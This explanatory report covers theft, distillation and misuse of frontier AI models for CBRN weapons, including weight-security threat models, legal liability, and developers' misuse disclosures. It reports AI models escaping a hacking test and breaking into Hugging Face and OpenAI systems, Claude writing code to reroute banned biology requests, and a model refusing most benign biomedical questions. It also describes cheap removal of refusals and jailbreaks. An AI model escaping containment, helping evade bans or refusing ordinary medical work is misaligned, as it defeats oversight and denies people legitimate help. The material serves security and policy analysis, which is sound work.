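# Theft and misuse of frontier AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons: threat models, security duties and liability

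## What theft, misuse and catastrophic liability mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its developer is the company that trains and controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Those developers had tested the models and could not rule out that they would help novices make weapons. If such help ever reaches someone who means to kill many people, the victims and the public will want to know how that person got access to the model, whether the developer had guarded it properly, and who pays for the harm.

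### Weights, and what a copy contains

A frontier model is a neural network, a huge web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, software feeds the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the connection strengths slightly each time the network makes a mistake. The final strengths are numbers called weights, which no engineer writes by hand. The model uses them for everything it has learned to do, from translating a letter to finding the fault in a failed experiment.

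The weights are also data, stored in files like any other. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes, which fits on ordinary hard drives. A copy works exactly as the original does when given the same request and settings.

A stolen copy is valuable because weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken these two, but the proportion between the costs matters more than the amounts. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which its units connect. For a large model, computing power means a group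 of specialised chips, owned or rented. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, partly because a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

A copied model keeps only some of its safeguards. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, changes the weights, so its effects carry over to any copy. Filters on requests and answers are separate programs on the developer's servers, and account monitoring depends on the developer seeing who asks for what. Someone running a copy on other machines therefore avoids both.

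Nor does the refusal training last long in hostile hands, since anyone who holds the weights can train them further. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even innocent further training can wear refusals away, and that filters cannot prevent changes to the weights. The work takes relatively few training examples and leaves the model's capabilities intact, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. It can be very cheap too. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's smaller Llama 2 models for under $200 without spoiling its performance. By October 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 results under "abliterated", the trade's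 word for a model that has lost its refusals, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found. (That is a count of search results, many of them presumably variants of the same few models.)

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that still works after a model is stolen, because the dangerous ability is weak or missing in the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge.

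### Four routes to a dangerous user

An intruder or a disloyal employee can steal the weights by copying them off the developer's systems. A rival or a criminal can distil the model, training another model on its answers to a great many requests, to copy part of its ability without taking its weights. A customer can misuse the developer's service by getting dangerous help from the model through an ordinary account. If the developer has published the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download them.

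These routes leave the developer with very different amounts of control. A customer's requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can notice a pattern, close the account and repair the weakness. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, and CBS News points out that it could do so partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. But Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies monitor for misuse with "mixed success" and have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

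Once a model's weights are on someone else's machine, the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them. This applies to both stolen and published models, but the developer of a published model chose to release it and could test it first with that in mind. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND did, however, count one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked irretrievably. RAND also defines five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs (SL1) to stopping a top-priority operation by the most capable states (SL5).

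Distillation is harder to classify, because developers routinely do it to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses Chinese firms of abusing the technique but accepts it as legitimate and useful in research. The safety worry, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) sets out, is that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because whoever trains the new model decides which answers to train it on and whether to add filters.

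### The four kinds of weapon

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A chemical weapon injures through the toxicity of a substance. A biological weapon uses an organism that causes disease, or a toxin that a living thing produces. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting or fusing atoms.

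For anyone other than a state, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes an industrial programme to make and which governments guard closely. Advice alone is therefore almost no help to a small group. A radiological weapon also depends on controlled material, but it demands much less skill and would normally kill far fewer people. Biological weapons depend more on knowledge and practised laboratory skill, although governments restrict access to the most dangerous agents. Chemical weapons fall in between, because treaties and export rules cover many of the ingredients, and production on any scale is difficult and dangerous for the people doing it.

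A model can supply information, so it matters most where information and skill are the bottleneck. There is dispute about how much it helps even in those cases. NTIA cautioned in 2024 that information may not be the highest barrier, since somebody still has to produce the agent with real equipment, and it asked researchers to analyse the four kinds of weapon separately. Bengio and colleagues also report that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious remaining hurdles for novices. But they add that models can now provide some of the practical know-how that people used to gain only in the laboratory, so the need for skill as well as knowledge is less reassuring than it once was.

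### Civil claims, negligence and strict liability

A civil claim is a lawsuit in which a person who has suffered harm (the plaintiff) asks a court to make someone else (the defendant) pay for it. It is separate from a prosecution, in which the state seeks to punish. The plaintiff generally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than proof of a crime requires. The rules below are the general pattern in the United States and other common-law systems, though details vary by country.

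Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her loss. A defendant can follow common practice and still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court compared the small price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without one, and found a breach of duty. A developer whose security matches that of its competitors could therefore still lose a negligence case if all of them had neglected a cheap precaution.

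Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the standard example, and in a modified form to makers of defective products. A company can be liable even if it took every sensible precaution, but the plaintiff must still show that the activity or product caused her harm.

That argument usually begins with the but-for test. If the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, that conduct was not a but-for cause and the claim normally fails, though courts relax the test in some situations, such as when two causes were each enough on their own. If an attacker used stolen weights, the victims would have to show that better security would have stopped the theft and that the attack would have failed without the model. The developer might reply that the attacker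 could have got the same help from an internet search or a free open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, so that reply will often need an answer.

Even a but-for cause may be too remote to create liability. An intervening act is something another person does after the defendant's conduct and before the harm. A deliberate crime is the classic example, and a court may hold that it breaks the legal link, leaving only the criminal responsible. A court is less likely to do so if the crime was foreseeable and the precaution the defendant failed to take was meant to prevent it. For example, a hotel that leaves a room without a working lock may have to compensate a guest whom an intruder attacks, because locks are meant to keep intruders out. Kierans and colleagues find a similar principle in nuclear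 power, where operators are liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should likewise be liable for the misuse of their systems. This is an argument from analogy, not a ruling about AI, and nuclear operators work under legislation written for their industry.

### Duties to the state and duties to victims

A legislature sets statutory duties in advance, such as requiring a developer to secure its weights or report a serious incident, and a public authority can penalise a failure even when nobody has been harmed. Any fine goes to the state rather than to the victims of an attack, who can sue under the statute only if the legislature gave them that right. Civil liability, by contrast, arises after an injury, and a company may owe damages even if it broke no statute.

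The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But the EU abandoned a companion proposal on civil claims, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025.

In many US states, a plaintiff can use a breach of a regulatory duty as evidence of negligence, sometimes as conclusive evidence, if the legislature meant the duty to protect people like her from that kind of harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards already have legal force in a similar way, because a judge deciding what was reasonable may consult documents such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They seem right that courts may consult the framework, but it leaves so much to the company's judgement that it is less clear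 how much it would help a court decide what was reasonable.

### What makes the liability catastrophic

Some statutes define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a sum of money. For civil liability, the important threshold is the point at which the defendant runs out of money. In a purely illustrative case, an attack kills 20,000 people and a court awards $5 million for each death. The damages total $100 billion, not counting injuries, clean-up or lost trade, and a developer with $30 billion in assets could pay less than a third of that. The company is judgment-proof for the remaining $70 billion, meaning that it cannot pay and that the threat of having to pay gives it no further reason to be careful. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear energy because the worst accidents in either field could exceed any industry's ability to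 compensate.

The attacker is most clearly to blame but least likely to pay compensation, because he may be dead, penniless or beyond the reach of the courts. If he worked for a foreign government, that government will probably claim immunity from suit. Victims then turn to the developer, which has money. But at least one crime by someone else comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, so the rules on causation and intervening acts matter far more than they do after an ordinary accident.

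Proving a claim is also difficult because the developer holds the records of who could reach the weights, what the safety tests found and which warnings staff raised. Kierans and colleagues argue that this opacity makes it hard to check safety claims or establish liability after the event. Lawsuits offer a partial remedy, since an American court can order a defendant to hand over documents once a claim has survived its first challenges. But if the attacker ran a stolen or downloaded copy, the best evidence of whether the model made a difference is the record of his prompts and the model's responses, which was on his own computer and which the developer never had.

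## How a model is stolen or copied

A thief or a rival can take three things from a developer. The first is the weights, which are the finished model. The second is the research ideas behind it, the techniques and design know-how that made the model good, which another laboratory can use to build its own. The third is part of the model's ability, which anyone who can query the model can copy by distillation. A group that wants a weapon would choose a different target from a company that wants a competing product.

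### What the taker still needs

Stolen weights take the least further work to use. The thief needs computing power, the model's architecture and some engineering skill, plus a little further training if he wants to remove the refusals, but he doesn't need research staff or a huge store of training data. Weights are therefore the most useful thing to steal for a small group planning an attack, but such a group is poorly placed to steal them. The more likely danger is probably that a state or a criminal gang steals the weights and then sells, shares or loses them.

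A stolen idea can make training a model far cheaper, but only for a thief with the computing power, data and staff to train one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. As an illustration, two years of progress at that rate amounts to three halvings, so a laboratory that obtained a rival's techniques from that period, and had none of them already, could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. That saving would be valuable to a state or a large company but of almost no use to a terrorist cell.

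A company that copies a model by training on its answers needs a capable starting model of its own, engineers to prepare the answers, and chips. Chips can be the hardest of these to get. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* quotes leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. The newsletter favours export controls, and the remarks support its case, but Liang had little obvious reason to invent such a weakness in front of his investors.

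### RAND's study of weight theft

Later work on protecting weights builds on a 2024 RAND study. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six national-security officials, and searched the public record for past attacks. They identified 38 attack vectors, ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

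| Category | What it covers | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using software flaws to run the attacker's own programs | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | Obtaining or misusing the logins of people with access | 4 |
| Undermining access control | Defeating the system that decides who may see what | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security | Finding a mistake in the set-up or a less protected copy | 3 |
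| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI systems, or copying a model through its answers | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines kept off the internet | 3 |
| Physical access | Entering buildings or handling equipment, up to an armed raid | 7 |
| Supply chain | Going through firms whose products or services the developer uses | 3 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, pressing or planting staff | 5 |

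Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Strong protection against one category of attack does little against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its model weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on their money, skill, numbers, equipment and existing access. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 covers professionals looking for easy opportunities, and OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. OC4 is a routine operation by a leading state cyber agency, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the best such agencies. By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND's security levels follow the same numbering, so SL3 means protection against OC3.

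The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes. Up to 30 others might be feasible for an attacker without state backing. OC3 includes disgruntled employees and terrorists as well as hackers, and for each attack RAND gave the class the score of whichever member was best at it.

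Each score is a rough estimate of whether a single operation would make progress towards stealing the weights from an average technology company with only basic security. It is not the chance of losing the model, because a complete theft usually takes several such steps in a row, and a well-defended developer would be harder to attack at most of them. RAND nevertheless thought its estimates might be too low, because skilled intruders often go undetected for years and states can cheaply launch another attack by reusing tools they have already paid for.

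The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker classes of attacker, and they came to share a concern about insiders. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, spies and what the strongest states can do. On AI-specific attacks, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. The study is therefore firmest on criminals and amateurs, and that part matters most in judging whether a developer neglected an obvious precaution.

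### Why research ideas are harder to guard

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for terabytes of data leaving the building. But an idea may fit in a sentence, and it exists in many places at once, including code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. It can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, and sometimes an employee gives it away by accident by saying too much at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for ideas. The experts they consulted rated spying and other routes outside computer networks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

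The main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know the whole of it. At higher levels of protection, this means isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. These measures slow research, and according to the study, a developer might reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its ideas. However, someone who steals the weights can learn some of the developer's methods from them.

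In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stealing trade secrets affects weapons risk more slowly and less directly than stealing model weights. Better methods would help another developer build a dangerous model sooner, and the harm would then depend on how carefully that developer controlled it.

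### Copying a model through its answers

The copier doesn't need to break in, because an ordinary customer could send each of the same requests. Developers object that copiers use false identities, evade bans on users in certain countries, and breach terms that forbid using the answers to train a rival model. Export controls don't fit the practice well. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of them, told Fortune (2026) that sending requests to a model through an API (the interface that lets one program use another) "is not exporting the model".

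The new model mainly learns the abilities that the questions drew out. If the answers include the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its conclusion, the new model can learn the method as well as the result. If the original refuses to discuss weapons, the copier has no weapons answers to train on without getting round the safeguards. The NSA, CISA and FBI listed the abilities they believe DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, were after. The lists range from legal work and creative writing to mathematics and software engineering, but neither includes biology or chemistry. This is only partly reassuring, because general skill at reasoning and at carrying out long tasks is also useful to a weapon-maker.

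Sources disagree about how much of a copy's ability comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that "much" of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Transformer was more cautious about Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model, writing that nobody knows how much of its advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its makers' own ingenuity. The cautious view seems right, because an outsider trying to find out would need to see Moonshot's training data and probably retrain the model without the copied answers.

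### The distillation accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had copied its models on a large scale. The same day, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models, according to Fox News. On 23 February Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

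Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators concentrated on software engineering and on agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

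Those figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many. The campaign becomes visible only when somebody connects the accounts, which helps explain how it could run for six weeks.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and listed the models each company had allegedly copied. They also said the companies reached the models through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and kept costs down by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

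Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies responded immediately. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry". According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, the foreign ministry in Beijing urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance. As reported, neither statement addressed the accounts or the dates.

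The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly good. Three American developers reported it separately, and Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators that the evidence was strong. But the developers are accusing their competitors, and some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. This may be only a drafting error or a confusion with later versions of V3, but it is a reason to treat the model-by-model lists with more caution than the general finding.

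At least one American company has done this too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. American developers also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the developers trained on their work without permission.

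The agencies want developers to check customers' identities more strictly, share information about suspicious accounts and look for usage that no single person could produce. They also recommend making answers less useful to suspected copiers, or switching those users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

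### Thefts of weights on the public record

Publicly known losses of weights are much rarer than reports of distillation. The leaks that RAND counted involved a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither leak required anyone to hack into the developer. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and the Mistral model leaked through an employee of a customer with early access.

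At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their models' weights, and for details of their defences. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, said that few cases of weight theft were known. The companies did not immediately respond to her. Khanna feared that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger humanity.

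A breach at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, shows how hard it can be to tell what an intruder took. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that in the second of two intrusions in October 2026, criminals came in through an outside cloud provider and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase is too vague to confirm that weights were stolen. Entry through a supplier was a known route, which RAND had listed as a category of attack two years earlier.

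The small number of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer whose monitoring failed may also not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### When the intruder is an AI system

RAND's scores described what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. Since then, AI models have become capable of breaking into computer systems themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of three of its models, with the usual safeguards switched off, when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar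 with the attack, who said it took hours and that a talented human would typically have needed a couple of weeks.

The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, the passwords and digital keys that give people and programs access. The intrusion into OpenAI raises the greater concern about theft, because OpenAI holds weights that thieves would badly want. An outside attacker would have a harder task, because these models started on OpenAI's own machines and few criminals could get equally capable models without safeguards.

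That last advantage may not hold for long. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report by an American developer on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI. The developer found that the model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It also cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

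Models like these could make RAND's estimates out of date in two ways. A small gang with a capable model may manage attacks that once took a larger and more skilled team, which would move it up a class. Attempts also become cheaper, so there will be more of them, and RAND's scores apply to a single operation. If one attempt had, for illustration, a 2% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices one can block the next, but more attempts would still raise the overall chance of success.

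The change matters less for the 12 of RAND's 38 vectors that involve entering premises or persuading or pressuring people, since hacking skill does little for most of them. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, but they do not always get the same help as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in, the safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked its requests, so the company turned to a Chinese model.

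## Misuse through the developer's service and through published weights

Most people who want dangerous help from a frontier model do not need to steal one, because they can open an account with the developer or download a model with public weights. The developer can do far more about misuse through an account than about misuse of downloaded weights.

### How a developer polices its own service

Refusal training is the safeguard closest to the user, because the model itself refuses and can draw on the whole conversation. But it has no information about the customer beyond that conversation, and people can prompt the model into complying, which is known as jailbreaking. Training a model to refuse more also tends to make it refuse harmless requests, though OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

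The filters on requests and answers are smaller AI systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. To save money, a cheap check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real customers' traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about CBRN weapons. However, all the researchers work for Anthropic, and outside the main testing programme, experts defeated an intermediate version after a great deal of effort.

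Developers can't tell from a request's content who is asking or why, so they also limit who gets their strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced one underlying model with two levels of protection. The public gets Fable, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* added a scheme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to explain who they are and what they plan to do, and directs those wanting its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a separate application. Even when vetting establishes that an applicant works at a genuine institution with proper biosafety rules, a colleague could still misuse the login, or the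 institution's funders could misuse the results.

Account investigators can review weeks of conversations and groups of linked accounts, which helps them find a project whose individual requests seem harmless. They can then ban the users and alert the authorities and other developers. But they often find the project only after the model has given some help, and they depend on records that the developer has agreed not to keep for some business customers.

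### The biological cases Anthropic disclosed

The fullest public account of these measures in practice is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, ranging from fraud to conventional weapons. Five of its case studies concern biology.

| Research | What the filters did | What Claude still did |
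|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked every exchange about the application | Later helped edit the project's research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Helped with planning, analysis and writing on two weak models |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Blocked nothing, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
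| Catalogue of animal venoms, for new medicines | Blocked little | Helped build the catalogue and design software |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Blocked little | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

The chikungunya proposal was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology requests to other developers' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change. One developer's strict filter therefore gives limited protection while other capable models will answer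 the same request.

In the bird-flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical because the two models involved could not do expert-level biology. The data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus, so the work was probably not just theoretical.

The filters let the venom and toxin work through largely by design. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of a catastrophe, and these users were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines. The company concluded that filters cannot allow beneficial work and prevent harm without a reliable way to determine the user's intent. It now thinks vetted access is the only safe way to offer a frontier model's full ability in biology.

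Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could serve good or harmful ends.

Anthropic wrote of the scientists in the five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Press coverage blurred this statement. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company "can't" assert that they intended harm, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, described the five cases as attempts at "malicious activity". Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion, because its introduction applies that phrase to all the operations in the report. A scientist may also not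 know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this, because the company withheld the institutions, the countries, and many of the agents and techniques. An independent biologist therefore can't judge whether the work was alarming or routine. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a user of X who complained, fairly, that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic's reason is that naming the scientists could expose them to harm. That is reasonable, but the company also has a commercial interest in a story that supports its vetting schemes and its campaign against resellers.

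On the other hand, the report contains admissions that a company inventing a flattering story would have left out, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the workaround. Anthropic also says it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with the authorities and the affected AI companies, who could contradict it. It seems reasonable to believe that the events happened but to reserve judgement on how dangerous they were.

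### The cost to ordinary science

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it blocked the queries anyway because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. At launch, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how much the safeguards affected biologists and doctors, since most sessions have nothing to do with their subjects.

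*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect with eight sets of standard test questions. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the set. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 92.3% of those refusals concerned the basic science that students learn before they treat patients.

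The 99.4% came from a test in which the model had to diagnose rare diseases from a list of symptoms. Many of the refused cases were severe inherited disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. The researchers retried the 1,115 refused cases with more neutral wording, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. Across the eight sets, it was at least as accurate as the other models when it answered, but this comparison may overstate its accuracy because the researchers scored it only on the questions it answered. Anthropic had said that a weaker model would take over blocked requests, but the researchers found no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they logged.

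Anthropic loosened the filters in August. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the company used expert advice to rewrite the rules separating permitted from restricted content, and retrained the filters on them. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

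Anthropic's filters therefore made both kinds of mistake during the same few months. They stopped one model from discussing children's metabolic disorders and let another write a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses. Making the filters either stricter or looser would have made one of these problems worse. Better filters can reduce both, but they can't distinguish a legitimate scientist from a weapon-maker when both would type the same words.

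### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

A developer's filters, monitoring and bans work only on its own servers. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguard left is the model's refusals, which are easy to remove. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own filters and monitoring, but a would-be attacker can avoid those companies.

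The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. In September 2026 the AI security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply. Even a quick fix would have protected only Moonshot's own service and later downloads.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe an early attempt to find out how much this matters. At a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, played bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They questioned the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a "Spicy" version with its safeguards removed. The organisers told them to state their murderous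 intentions openly, so that the ordinary model's refusals would stand in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

The ordinary version almost always refused, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to succeed, although one came very close. The model's invented facts and references wasted much of the participants' time. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200. The organisers spent about $20 more on further training with virology papers, which did not noticeably improve the model.

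The experiment showed convincingly that safeguards don't protect a published model. It was much weaker evidence about the danger of an attack, because someone with a plan is still far from having a virus. It also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other tools such as an internet search. Gopal and colleagues based their warning on future models, and proposed making developers liable for catastrophic misuse of weights they release.

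Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 outperforms Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it acknowledges that K3 still trails the best closed models overall. The software comparison doesn't measure K3's ability in biology. But Bengio and colleagues put the general gap between open and closed models at less than a year, so the extrapolation that Gopal and colleagues had to make in 2023 is now much shorter.

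Distillation may shorten it further. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological work even when the copied answers contain little biology, because general reasoning ability carries over. Many of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation also publish their weights, so an ability that one developer guards with filters and vetting could reappear in a model that anyone can download.

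### The argument over open weights

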